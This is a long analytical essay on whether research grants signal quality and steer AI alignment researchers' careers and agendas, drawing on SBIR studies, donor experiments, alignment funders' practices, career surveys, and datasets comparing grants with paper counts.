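The debate over whether grants attract other money by impressing people is older and sharper in economics, where it concerns start-ups. Since 1982 the US government has given small technology firms research grants through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. Firms that win these grants are more likely to raise venture capital afterwards.

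*The Government as Venture Capitalist* (Lerner, 1999) compared winners with similar firms over a decade and concluded that the awards certified quality. The winners grew faster, but only in regions with a lot of venture capital, and firms that won several awards did no better than firms that won one. We would expect this if investors learned what they needed to know from the first award and the money itself mattered little.

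Lerner also tested whether officials had merely picked firms that would have succeeded anyway. Lerner and Kegler's *Evaluating the Small Business Innovation Research Program* explains that outside investors find it hard to value a firm whose main asset is an idea, so a government award should be most useful to them in high-technology industries. Success is also harder to predict in those industries, so if officials were only picking firms already likely to succeed, awards should be linked to growth mostly in low-technology industries. Lerner found a much stronger link in high-technology ones.

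*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used better data and reached a different conclusion. The Department of Energy, which runs part of SBIR, let Howell use its confidential rankings of applicants. Officials ranked the firms in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office set the number. Howell could therefore compare firms on either side of the cutoff, as Bol and colleagues did with Dutch scientists. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version with data on 7,436 firms, reports that a first grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

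Howell considered three ways a grant could have this effect:

- **Certification.** If a grant is a sign of quality, the officials' rankings must contain information about quality. Highly ranked firms should then do better than low-ranked ones, even among firms that all won or all lost. They did not.
- **Cash.** Investors might prefer a firm simply because it has more money. But first-stage winners could apply for a second grant of $1 million, and this seemed to have little or no effect on their chance of raising venture capital.
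- **Prototyping.** A firm can use the money to show that its technology works. First-stage winners produced three times as many patents within three years, mostly because of young firms and firms that had never had a patent.

Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that wanted to generate electricity from ocean waves, won its first grant in May 2011 and used it to test a prototype. Six months later it raised $1.6 million from investors. Its chief executive told Howell that the tests had helped, but that the grant had not served as an endorsement. Nearly all the thirty venture capitalists Howell interviewed took the same view of these grants.

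The ranking test shows what investors should conclude from a grant, not what they actually conclude. Investors never saw the rankings, so some may have believed that the department could spot good firms. The interviews can't settle this, because few investors would want to admit that a government award had swayed them. Howell says that certification can't be ruled out but seems unable to explain an effect this large.

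Lerner's results also fit the prototyping explanation quite well. A firm that has shown its technology works doesn't need to show it again, so extra awards would add little. A prototype, like a certificate, should be most useful in high-technology industries, because outsiders find firms there hard to judge.

A European Union programme provides a more direct test. The SME Instrument offered small firms grants of up to €2.5 million, and firms that scored well but went unfunded because the budget had run out received a certificate, the Seal of Excellence. Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022), in *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, studied 14,904 applications from 2014 to 2017, of which 719 won grants. Winning a grant more than doubled a firm's chance of raising private equity. Firms with only the seal did no better than other firms without a grant.

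This is strong evidence that the seal did not persuade investors of a firm's quality, but about 36% of applicants got one, five times as many as got a grant. Investors would learn more from a label that only a few applicants received. They could also see from the seal that the firm had not won a grant.

### Donors who cannot check

Many charitable donors can't examine a charity the way venture capitalists examine a firm before investing, so the name of an earlier funder may matter more to them. The economists Dean Karlan and John List tested this in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?* (2020). They worked with an international charity that wrote to people who had never given to it, offering to match their donations. Some letters named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source of the matching money, and others didn't name the source.

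The charity got the same match in both cases, so the letters differed only in whether they named the foundation. The letters that named it brought in more and larger gifts, and the effect continued after the matching offer ended. Karlan and List think donors took the foundation's involvement as a sign that the charity was good. Some donors may instead have liked being associated with a famous name, but that is a less natural explanation for the gifts people kept making after the match ended.

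### What should carry over to alignment

Alignment research is harder to judge than molecular biology, so the link that Azoulay and colleagues found between uncertainty and reputation should hold there too. A grant to a new group with an unfamiliar agenda should change more opinions than the same grant to an established laboratory. The effect they found was small, but it may be larger in alignment. Biologists can try to reproduce a paper's results and form their own view within a year or two, while some alignment agendas won't face a real test until much more capable systems exist. Until then, researchers have less evidence to weigh against a funder's opinion.

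Prototyping should matter most for agendas that can produce a convincing result within one grant, such as interpretability, where researchers can test their methods on planted flaws. An agent foundations group may have only part of a proof to show, and few people can assess it. If no prototype is possible, other funders must rely on somebody's opinion or do without evidence. Funders can also combine results and opinions, as in MIRI's 2017 renewal, which rested on a finished result and one outside expert's opinion of it.

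Investors in Howell's study who lost money by trusting the Department of Energy's choices would eventually stop trusting them. Alignment funders get little such feedback, so they could keep treating another funder's grants as informative even if those grants were no more informative than the department's rankings.

How much a grant sways other funders also depends on who they are. Coefficient Giving has dozens of staff who can read proposals, so a small grant from someone else should not sway them much. An individual donor choosing between two alignment groups is more like the people who received Karlan and List's letters. The reactions of MIRI's donors to Open Philanthropy's 2016 review are consistent with this, although nobody could separate the signal's effect from the money's there.

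Someone could run a test like the European one in alignment by checking whether the projects on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of unfunded recommendations later raised more than similar applicants rated slightly lower. If they did, the recommendation alone would have attracted the extra money.

### No more than half the budget

Open Philanthropy tied its 2017 grant to MIRI to other donors' gifts, in line with its preference for supplying no more than half of an organisation's money. According to MIRI's announcement, Open Philanthropy wanted to make coordination between funders easier and keep recipients independent, and it worried that an organisation's finances would be "'fragile' as a result of being overly dependent on us".

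For an organisation at this limit, a $10,000 donation may make room for another $10,000 from the large funder, and losing that donor may cost the organisation $20,000. Open Philanthropy said it might give MIRI more if MIRI found extra outside support, but only if MIRI could use the money well and the extra spending was valuable enough.

The limit ties the size of the grant to what everyone else gives, so onlookers may mistake other donors' enthusiasm for the funder's own when a grant grows. Those donors may in turn be waiting for the large funder's opinion, in which case each side's decision depends on the other's.

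The preference only partly achieves its purpose if other donors don't judge the organisation for themselves. For example, a group might have a $2 million budget, half of it from a large funder and half from many donors who gave because the large funder did. If the large funder withdraws, the others may take that as a bad sign and leave too, and the group could lose nearly all of its income instead of half.

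Other funders also give too little for Coefficient to apply the limit everywhere. In Manifund's figures for 2025, Coefficient gave $409 million and all the other funders together gave about $157 million. If recipients had no other income, Coefficient could have given at most about $157 million without exceeding half of any budget. Many recipients have other income, such as university funds or government grants, so the actual maximum would have been higher. Coefficient evidently makes exceptions to the limit, since it was Resolution's only funder when it made its $160 million grant.

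### Five funders behind one group

It is hard to tell from public information whether one funder followed another, as with FAR.AI's recent funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund, which an association of AI companies supports. FAR.AI calls the funding "a strong vote of confidence" in its research agenda.

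How strong depends on whether the five decided independently, because a funder that merely copied another adds nothing to the first one's judgement.

FAR.AI gives only the total, with no amounts or dates for individual funders, so an outsider can't tell what order the grants came in. Even dates would be of limited help, because a funder can hear about another's decision months before it is announced, and the last funder to pay may have decided first but had slower paperwork. To find out who followed whom, someone would have to ask each funder what it knew about the others when it decided.

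The five funders may have been endorsing different things. FAR.AI planned to spend the money on expanding its research team from 15 people to more than 30, a technical governance group, a fellowship programme for more than 20 people a year, and a larger series of workshops. A funder that paid for workshops may have no view on FAR.AI's technical research.

### Projects that another funder turned down

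Other funders' decisions can also expose a small fund to what economists call adverse selection. Researchers may stop looking for money once a large funder funds their projects, so the small fund chooses from a pool with a disproportionate share of projects the large funder rejected.

According to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, almost 40% of the Department of Energy's first-stage SBIR winners never applied for the $1 million second grant, and a disproportionate number of them had already raised venture capital. The rules discouraged firms that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors. Many of the firms that private investors liked best had therefore dropped out before officials chose the second-stage winners.

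The harm can be large even if the small fund is as good a judge as the large one. If half of all projects are good, and each funder likes 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, a small fund that saw every project would be right about 70% of the ones it liked. If the large funder had already examined every project and funded the ones it liked, only 30% of those left would be good, and the small fund would be right about half of the ones it liked. If the large funder had examined only one project in five, the small fund would still be right about 68%.

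A small fund needs to know whether anyone has examined a project before, but often doesn't know. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund described several cases, changing details to protect the applicants. One applicant presented a research idea as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was a common line of work. Another had received an earlier grant and produced no results and no explanation. In other cases the fund found credible evidence of serious misconduct, such as plagiarism or faked data. Other donors later funded many of these projects.

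Some donors told one of the fund's managers that they had backed certain projects because they were sure the fund would back them too, and they could pay faster. The fund had already rejected several of those projects.

The fund didn't publish its objections because some rested on private information and a public list of failings could discourage good people from applying. The grantmaker also worried that published rejections would start an information cascade. Telling another funder in confidence avoids some of these problems, but other funders often didn't ask.

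A small fund would also be wrong to assume the worst about every unfunded project. Most rejected projects had nothing scandalous about them, and the fund that rejected them thought they would achieve too little for the money. The grantmaker also gave an example of too much caution. While the fund was still looking into minor concerns about an applicant, another funder made the grant, apparently without the same checks, and none of the concerns turned out to matter.

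How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad project can do. A member of Manifund's team compared this kind of grantmaking to investing in very young companies, where missing one enormous success is worse than paying for 99 failures. If one project out of 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, funding all of them does a net 600 units of good. If instead two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding all of them does a net 1,000 units of harm. The team member thought the first case was closer to the truth, but said the examples had made them somewhat more inclined to ask the Long-Term Future Fund before making a grant.

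## How funding enters researchers' career choices

A funder can spread its money over dozens of projects, but a researcher usually works on one agenda at a time and may stay with it for years. Before committing, the researcher has to consider whether they can earn a salary working on the agenda as well as whether it is likely to work, and a grant can change both.

### One researcher's choice

Suppose Hannah is finishing a master's degree in mathematics and has two offers. One is from an interpretability lab that has just announced a large grant from the funder in the earlier examples, which backs 70% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones. The other is from a small fund that would pay her to work alone on agent foundations. The fund supports talented newcomers whatever they study, so she learns nothing from its offer about whether the agenda is good.

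| What Hannah considers | Interpretability | Agent foundations | What the large grant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $90,000 a year | $60,000 a year | Resource effect |
| How long the money lasts | Two years | One year | Resource effect |
| Supervision | Weekly, by a senior researcher | A monthly call | Resource effect, if the grant pays for the supervisor's time |
| Skills she could use elsewhere | Programming and experiments | Writing proofs | Little, since this depends on other employers |
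| Chance that the agenda is good | 61%, up from 40% | 55% | Signal effect |
| Chance of another job afterwards | Higher than before | Uncertain | Signal effect |

The last two rows are both signal effects, but Hannah learns different things from them. She might think the funder is wrong about interpretability and still expect it to keep funding interpretability jobs.

If she joins the laboratory, someone who sees only her choice can't tell whether the pay, the supervision or the signal decided it.

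### What researchers say about funding

Researchers seldom mention funders when they explain their own careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, only 14 (4%) named Open Philanthropy, but 60% named a programme or organisation that its capacity-building team was funding. The most common were university groups, named by 25%, and the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, named by 20%. A grant can therefore affect someone's career even if that person doesn't consider the funder a major influence.

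The funder ran this survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and the published account gives no response rate. For a similar survey in 2020, Open Philanthropy reported that 217 of the 242 people it invited replied, or 90%. But it had invited people whose careers it and its advisers considered promising, so even with a high response rate, the survey was likely to miss people who had left the field after losing a grant.

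In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Alumni placed more value on the people they met, with 82% calling their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of it, and 72% saying the same of mentorship. Pay evidently wasn't decisive for everyone, but someone who could go without it for a few months might not be able to do so for two years.

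MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies, but did not report a response rate. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The CV and the reference help certify a researcher's ability, but employers who rely on them are trusting MATS and its mentors, not the programme's funders.

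*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes two older surveys that asked more directly about money. In the first, from early 2021, 31 academics were less concerned about funding than 89 people working in industry. In the second, only two of 61 people surveyed about an introductory AI safety course planned to seek funding next, while the vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Since grants pay for many of those positions, the answers probably understate how much funding mattered. The analysis gives no response rate for either survey.

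None of these surveys separates the effect of pay on researchers' choice of agenda from the effect of their beliefs about which agendas are promising. A survey could do this by asking interpretability researchers whether they would switch to another agenda for the same salary.

### Three researchers and their grants

Some researchers keep their agenda after losing funding. Abram Demski worked on MIRI's agent foundations team until MIRI closed it in 2024. He studies when an AI system that can modify itself would preserve properties that make it safe. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he wrote that he had been out of work for over a month and had no new funding, but mainly expected to continue the same research. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to do so.

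Demski's choice shows that losing a salary does not always change a researcher's topic, at least in the short run. But he had already spent much of the year's research time dealing with MIRI's decision, applying for grants and looking for jobs. According to a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, several former MIRI researchers applied for funding together but received only small amounts, so it seemed they would have to apply separately.

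In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, the programmer rmoehn (2020) described giving up after four years. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers in 2016, had paid for nine months of work on programs based on his own ideas about breaking hard questions into easier ones. According to rmoehn's timeline, work on a similar program began months before this funding, so the money does not seem to have steered rmoehn, a newcomer, to Christiano's agenda. After the funded work, two funds rejected rmoehn's applications.

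rmoehn left partly because of the two rejections. The post also mentions gaps in mathematics and machine learning, living far from other alignment researchers and enjoying software development more. rmoehn regretted jumping between areas and "starting from scratch everytime".

Marius Hobbhahn began doing safety research alongside his doctorate in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, then joined MATS. There he concluded that deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals, was the biggest problem in the field and that nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo Research to build them. The grant gave him time for research, but he chose his agenda partly because other people were not working on it. His account is one of eight that Coefficient's grantmaker collected from people she thought were doing important work, so it is weak evidence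 of how often funded researchers choose agendas this way.

### The cost of changing agendas

If researchers could change agendas freely, a misleading grant would do little lasting harm, because they could leave as soon as better evidence appeared. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that moving away from past work is usually costly. They compared the journals cited in each paper with the journals its author had cited in the previous three years. If *a* and *b* list how often each journal appears in the new and old references, then:

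distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The distance is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if the two lists share no journals. For example, suppose half of a biologist's past references were to journal A and half to journal B. A new paper that splits its references equally between A and a third journal, C, has a distance of 0.5.

Hill and colleagues applied this measure to about 26 million papers and counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers closest to their authors' past work, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of the most distant. The penalty for changing direction also appeared during the Covid-19 pandemic, an outside event that drew many scientists into a new subject. This suggests that the penalty doesn't arise only because scientists move when their work is already going badly.

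In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer thought an earlier version of the paper paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty. For example, if readers take longer to notice a newcomer's papers, early citation counts would make the work look worse than it is. Citation counts would also be a poor measure of alignment work, because many alignment researchers publish on forums instead of in journals.

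Newcomers to a field are also at a disadvantage, though it appears to be modest. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied all 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American university from 2013 to 2023. They measured the distance between each applicant's previous subject and the new one by comparing the text of papers in the two fields. After allowing for grades and other differences, they found that the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average change graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time, but they published about as much as the others and were cited about as often.

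A recommendation from someone in the new field may help a researcher move there. In the main analysis of Xiang and colleagues, it reduced the admission penalty by about three quarters. This reduction was not statistically significant, though it was with two other measures of distance. If the same is true in alignment, a newcomer with a mentor in the new agenda should find it easier to move than one with only a grant.

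The cost of moving can keep researchers in an agenda after the signal that drew them there has proved wrong. Suppose Hannah learns after two years that the funder backed interpretability because of a mistake, so she returns to her original estimates: a 40% chance that interpretability is good and 55% for agent foundations. A year of her work is worth 100 units on a good agenda and 20 on a bad one:

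interpretability: 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 20 = 52

agent foundations: 0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 20 = 64

If she were starting again, she would choose agent foundations. But suppose that moving would reduce the value of her work by 30% for three years. She would lose about 58 units in those years and gain 12 a year from the better agenda, so she would need almost five years to make up the loss. If she expects transformative AI within three years, or can find only one year of funding, she has good reason to stay in her current agenda.

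### Companies, mentors and progress in AI

AI companies can change a researcher's agenda without any grant. When Evan Hubinger left MIRI for Anthropic, he expected to spend much of his time on how to use predictive AI systems safely, an agenda he had been developing for about six months. But he wrote in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* that he might end up working on something completely different. By 2024 he was leading a team on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it.

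One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey planned to pause a doctorate to join that team. The respondent expected the work to be directly useful and wanted experience with frontier models, a stronger CV and savings. People with several reasons for a decision may not know which of them would have been enough alone.

Limited access to models and computing also restricts what people outside AI companies can study. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company contributed to the UK's Alignment Project partly to support conceptual work that researchers can pursue outside frontier laboratories. A theorist who applies for this funding may prefer theory, or may be unable to run large experiments.

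Mentors have a more direct influence on newcomers. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 20 mentors for 63 participants, so the interests of 20 people largely determined which topics were available. MATS says it had about 100 mentors for roughly 120 places by summer 2026, which gave newcomers a much wider choice. In the final stage, candidates now apply to particular mentors, so someone may choose interpretability because an interpretability researcher is willing to supervise them.

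Progress in AI changes people's views of which problems are urgent. As language models improved, one of the eight people in Coefficient's collection became more convinced that safety work was needed. Another left a 2022 workshop persuaded that AI safety mattered but less convinced that theoretical work was the right approach. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that people who expect human-level AI within two years may not want to write papers. Such people would also have little reason to start on a theory that needs ten years of work, even if funders supported it.

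The survey questions covered whole careers or a single programme, not the choice between agendas, so the answers can't be used to rank these influences. Respondents mentioned mentors, peers and university groups much more often than funders, but some of those mentors and groups depend on grants, so their influence is partly due to funding.

### Senior researchers

Senior researchers have the most evidence of their own to weigh against a funder's opinion. A large grant didn't persuade MIRI's leaders that their agenda was working. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI its largest grant, $7.7 million, in February 2020. According to MIRI's later account, Nate Soares wrote that December that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue focusing on it. The grant supported MIRI as a whole, so it could keep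 paying staff while its leaders looked for a better plan.

Some career changes by senior researchers have little to do with grants. Geoffrey Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that when he left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He later returned to alignment and went on to lead Resolution.

Newcomers can also learn different things from grants to senior researchers. In its *May 2021* (2021) grant report, the Long-Term Future Fund announced $35,000 for John Wentworth's independent research and up to $200,000 for David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge. Four of the fund's six managers had given Wentworth's grant the highest possible score, so a newcomer who judged their enthusiasm by the amount would have underestimated it. But a newcomer who needed a position had more reason to care about Krueger's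 grant, because it would pay for doctoral students.

### Academics with tenure

A university normally keeps paying a tenured professor who loses a grant, so funders have less power over what the professor studies. A grant mostly determines whether the professor can pay students and buy computing. It may also encourage the professor to describe existing work in new terms.

Through its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers, many of them at universities. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied part of the money, reviewed the projects after a year and a half in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). It had become more worried that some researchers described their proposals as safety work but continued what they would have done anyway.

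Many of the projects were planned for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. A grant of that size might pay for a side project but was unlikely to change the direction of a whole laboratory. Open Philanthropy thought nine of the projects were promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. It thought eight others went to people or organisations somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. It had not reviewed them in depth.

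The grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The review did not record how many stayed in AI safety after their funding ended, and most of the projects still had more than a year left.

### Newcomers on one-year grants

Newcomers depend most on a funder's next decision. A person with a one-year grant may have to start applying for more money after nine months, before the first project has produced much. Even some three-year projects in the 2015 programme received their money as successive one-year grants, which made hiring harder to plan. Unlike a professor, an independent researcher had no salary to fall back on if a later payment failed to arrive. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had tried living on short-term grants and found it too stressful.

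Newcomers have less evidence of their own about which agendas are good, so they have more reason to trust a funder's choice. But a personal grant is not necessarily an endorsement of the recipient's topic, and a newcomer who treats it as one could stay with the topic for the wrong reason.

Transformer describes how young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the AI safety community. That makes the field easier to enter, but researchers whose agenda loses its funding may have little to show employers outside it. The most common publication among MATS alumni in 2024 was a LessWrong post, which 45% of respondents had written. Other alignment groups may value such a post, but a university department hiring in another subject probably won't.

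More money won't immediately make grant-funded positions secure. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that the shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new funding by years. A newcomer who chooses an agenda because a funder has announced a large budget could therefore run out of money before the funder assesses their application.

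## Whether alignment research follows the money

If grants often change what researchers work on, an agenda that gains money should later gain more people and papers than agendas that don't. Checking this requires sorting both grants and papers by agenda. Funders rarely publish their grants that way, so outsiders have had to do the sorting.

### Grants and papers side by side

In July 2026 a LessWrong user published a dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026. It includes 79 grants worth $763.6 million, most of them sorted by research direction. For 23 directions, the author also counted papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication, by searching titles and abstracts for typical phrases.

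The author's main finding is that money and attention are out of step. For each direction, the author compared the number of papers with the number its grants would have produced at the field's average rate:

ratio = papers / (average papers per dollar × grants)

Interpretability has a ratio of about 37. Its papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but the dataset has only $1.04 million in interpretability grants. The dataset has $96.7 million in grants for evaluations, none from before 2024 and nearly all from 2024 and 2025, which puts evaluations close to the average. Agent foundations has fewer papers than its grants would predict.

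If these figures were right, one of the largest agendas in the field would have grown with almost no grant funding. But the figure of 37 depends on how much interpretability funding the author found.

### Missing interpretability grants

Open Philanthropy's own pages list six grants totaling $6.15 million, about six times the dataset's total for interpretability. Open Philanthropy gave $2.64 million over four years to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, for work led by Nora Belrose. It also gave $1 million for research at Harvard on whether language models form internal models of their users and themselves, and $737,000 to the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group for research, course materials and mentoring.

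The other three grants went to David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University. Open Philanthropy gave it $562,128 over two years, then $116,072 for a postdoctoral researcher (Open Philanthropy, *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, 2023). The largest grant was $1.1 million (Open Philanthropy, *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)*, 2024).

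The ratio falls quickly as the table counts more money. The table adds the grants to Leap Labs and Timaeus, and a $743,500 grant to Stanford listed by Longterm Wiki. The last row adds a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company. The dataset includes that investment but excludes it from the grant totals because investors expect a return.

| Interpretability money counted | Total | Ratio |
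|---|---|---|
| The dataset's grants | $1.04M | 37 |
| Six Open Philanthropy grants | $6.15M | 6 |
| Those six, plus Stanford, Leap Labs and Timaeus | $8.68M | 4 |
| All nine, plus the investment in Goodfire | $58.68M | 0.7 |

These calculations assume that the nine grants already include the dataset's $1.04 million, but adding it separately would change little. With Goodfire included, interpretability has fewer papers than expected for its funding, the opposite of the result from the dataset.

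The true ratio may not be 4 or 0.7, because the dataset also omits money for other directions. It includes only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations, whereas the outside count of the funder's 2024 grants found about $19 million. If the dataset omitted the same share of every direction's money, interpretability's ratio would still be 37.

Its 79 grants are a small part of the public record. *Announcing Trace* reports that Manifund's database has more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion, though some are for other causes such as animal welfare.

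Some of the 79 entries are totals or budgets rather than individual grants. The $144 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the sum of six annual totals. Budgets for government AI bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union make up nearly four fifths of the money for evaluations. The UK's £100 million AI taskforce counts as field-building, although its successor, the AI Security Institute, also does technical research.

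Money that passes through an intermediary is also hard to classify. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page describes a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy that FAR.AI passes on to other researchers. Some of it funds a project to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs, but someone who saw only the grant to FAR.AI wouldn't know to count any of the money as interpretability funding.

### Government money and philanthropy

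The dataset's author also concluded that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. The dataset's figures make this plausible for 2023. The UK committed its £100 million (about $125 million) that year, while Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $42 million.

Later totals don't show that the change lasted. Government funding in the dataset totals $339 million across all years. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 alone and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It published these figures in September 2026, so the author could not have used them.

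The government sum also includes multi-year budgets, such as Canada's $36.5 million over five years and Australia's $19.7 million over four. It includes the Alignment Project's full £27 million, although OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that. Coefficient's figures are commitments too, and some of its largest grants last two or three years, but spreading them out would not close a gap this large.

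### What counts as attention

The paper counts depend heavily on the search terms. When the author dropped the bare search term "interpretability", which was matching papers from all over machine learning, the count for that direction fell severalfold. The ratio is proportional to the number of papers, so it would have fallen by the same factor.

Agent foundations seems to have few papers partly because an arXiv search for the term misses some of the work. The term is newer than much of the research, so many older papers don't use it, and many researchers in the area publish on forums instead of arXiv.

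Other counts of the whole field also differ. The dataset has about 7,700 distinct safety papers from 2021 to 2025. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a search that started with about 350 papers, followed citations to them, and ended with about 3,000.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a language model rather than phrase searches to classify the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It identifies 2,328 AI safety papers, of which 28% were about interpretability. Agent foundations had 27 papers, and control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, had nine.

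The project also checked whether the safety papers had links to known safety organisations or funders. In 2019, five of nine did, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 papers available in full did. The true numbers are probably higher, because the project looked only for organisations on a fixed list, and only on each paper's first page and in the first part of its acknowledgments. Even so, most of the recent growth seems to have come from researchers without a detectable grant or employer in the field. Funders may still have influenced some of them through calls for proposals or by making a topic look important.

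### A second map of the field

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts a year's work into about 70 agendas. For many of them, it lists researchers, funders, notable papers and posts, and estimated full-time staff. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers collected about 3,300 links, used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, and sorted the rest by hand.

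The review and the LessWrong dataset differ most on how much support interpretability has. The dataset's author wrote that interpretability depended almost entirely on one funder. The review lists Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Long-Term Future Fund and university groups among the funders of its branches. It estimates that 100 to 200 people work on one branch alone, reverse-engineering the computations inside networks. Even at $100,000 per person, 100 people would cost $10 million a year, nearly ten times the dataset's total for all of interpretability.

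*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) also supports the view that interpretability is well staffed. It estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, with interpretability among the three largest categories.

The sources also disagree about agent foundations. The dataset describes it as a faded direction and lists only one event since 2021, MIRI's move to policy. The review lists ten papers and posts on agent foundations from a single year, and another 20 on three closely related theoretical agendas.

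The three sources also differ on which topics get the most attention. For every paper on training models with human preferences, the dataset has 0.4 interpretability papers in 2025, the conference count has 1.4 over all its years, and the review has about 13. The categories don't match exactly, but much of the gap comes from what each source includes. The dataset counts any paper with the right phrases, including routine work on commercial models, while the reviewers chose work they considered relevant to safety.

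The review gives no funding figures, so it can't replace those in the dataset. The previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, was meant to show funders how much each agenda had received, "but this proves to be hard". The 2025 reviewers stopped collecting public funding figures.

The 2025 review isn't fully independent, because Coefficient Giving, the largest funder it covers, paid for it. The review also contains some errors. One reader reported that its entry for AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected alignment ideas, listed three papers or posts under invented titles and linked to a critique that didn't exist.

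Comparing editions of the *Shallow review* doesn't reliably show how agendas have changed. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), one entry on evaluations covered several groups with about 63 staff in total. The 2025 edition has 12 entries for evaluations, so adding up their staff estimates would count some people more than once.

### What could make grants and papers rise together

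Even complete records of grants and papers would not show that the grants caused the papers, because funders may follow research that already looks promising. Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI after MIRI's paper on logical induction, and it had supported Bau's laboratory at least three times before the $1.1 million grant. In a chart of annual totals, funders following promising research can look the same as grants producing research.

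Advances in AI can also attract funders and researchers at the same time. Once language models could act as agents, there was more reason both to fund tests of their abilities and to write papers about them. Interpretability papers grew about 9.5-fold from 2021 to 2025, while the LessWrong dataset's count of all safety papers grew about 11-fold. The two counts use different searches, but interpretability seems to have grown mostly along with the rest of the field.

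Small grants can have effects that are easy to overlook. In July 2023, two Manifund regrantors gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, a platform for examining the inner workings of language models. Manifund reports that Bloom and Neuronpedia later collaborated on widely used interpretability tools. Bloom used the money to release SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler parts.

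The next year, Anthropic published a prominent study using sparse autoencoders, and Google DeepMind released a free collection of them. The number of interpretability papers then rose from 257 in 2024 to 657 in 2025. Bloom's software probably helped some of those researchers, but so did the companies' work, and annual totals don't show how much each contributed.

The delay between a grant and the papers it funds can hide the grant's effect. Suppose an agenda receives $1 million and $5 million in alternate years, and every $1 million produces ten papers a year later. The agenda then produces 50 papers in each year it receives $1 million and ten in each year it receives $5 million. Someone who compared grants and papers from the same year would conclude that money reduced research, although the grants paid for every paper.

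### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would start from when researchers could first have learned what a funder wanted. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy announced $14.5 million for projects proposed in response to its October 2021 call. A study that started from April would miss anyone who had already changed topic because of the call.

The next step is to compare similar agendas before and after an announcement. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call starred eight of its 21 research areas, so a study could compare starred areas with unstarred ones. As an invented example, suppose papers in a starred area rose from 20 to 50 after the call, while papers in a similar unstarred area rose from 100 to 200:

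relative growth = (50 / 20) / (200 / 100) = 1.25

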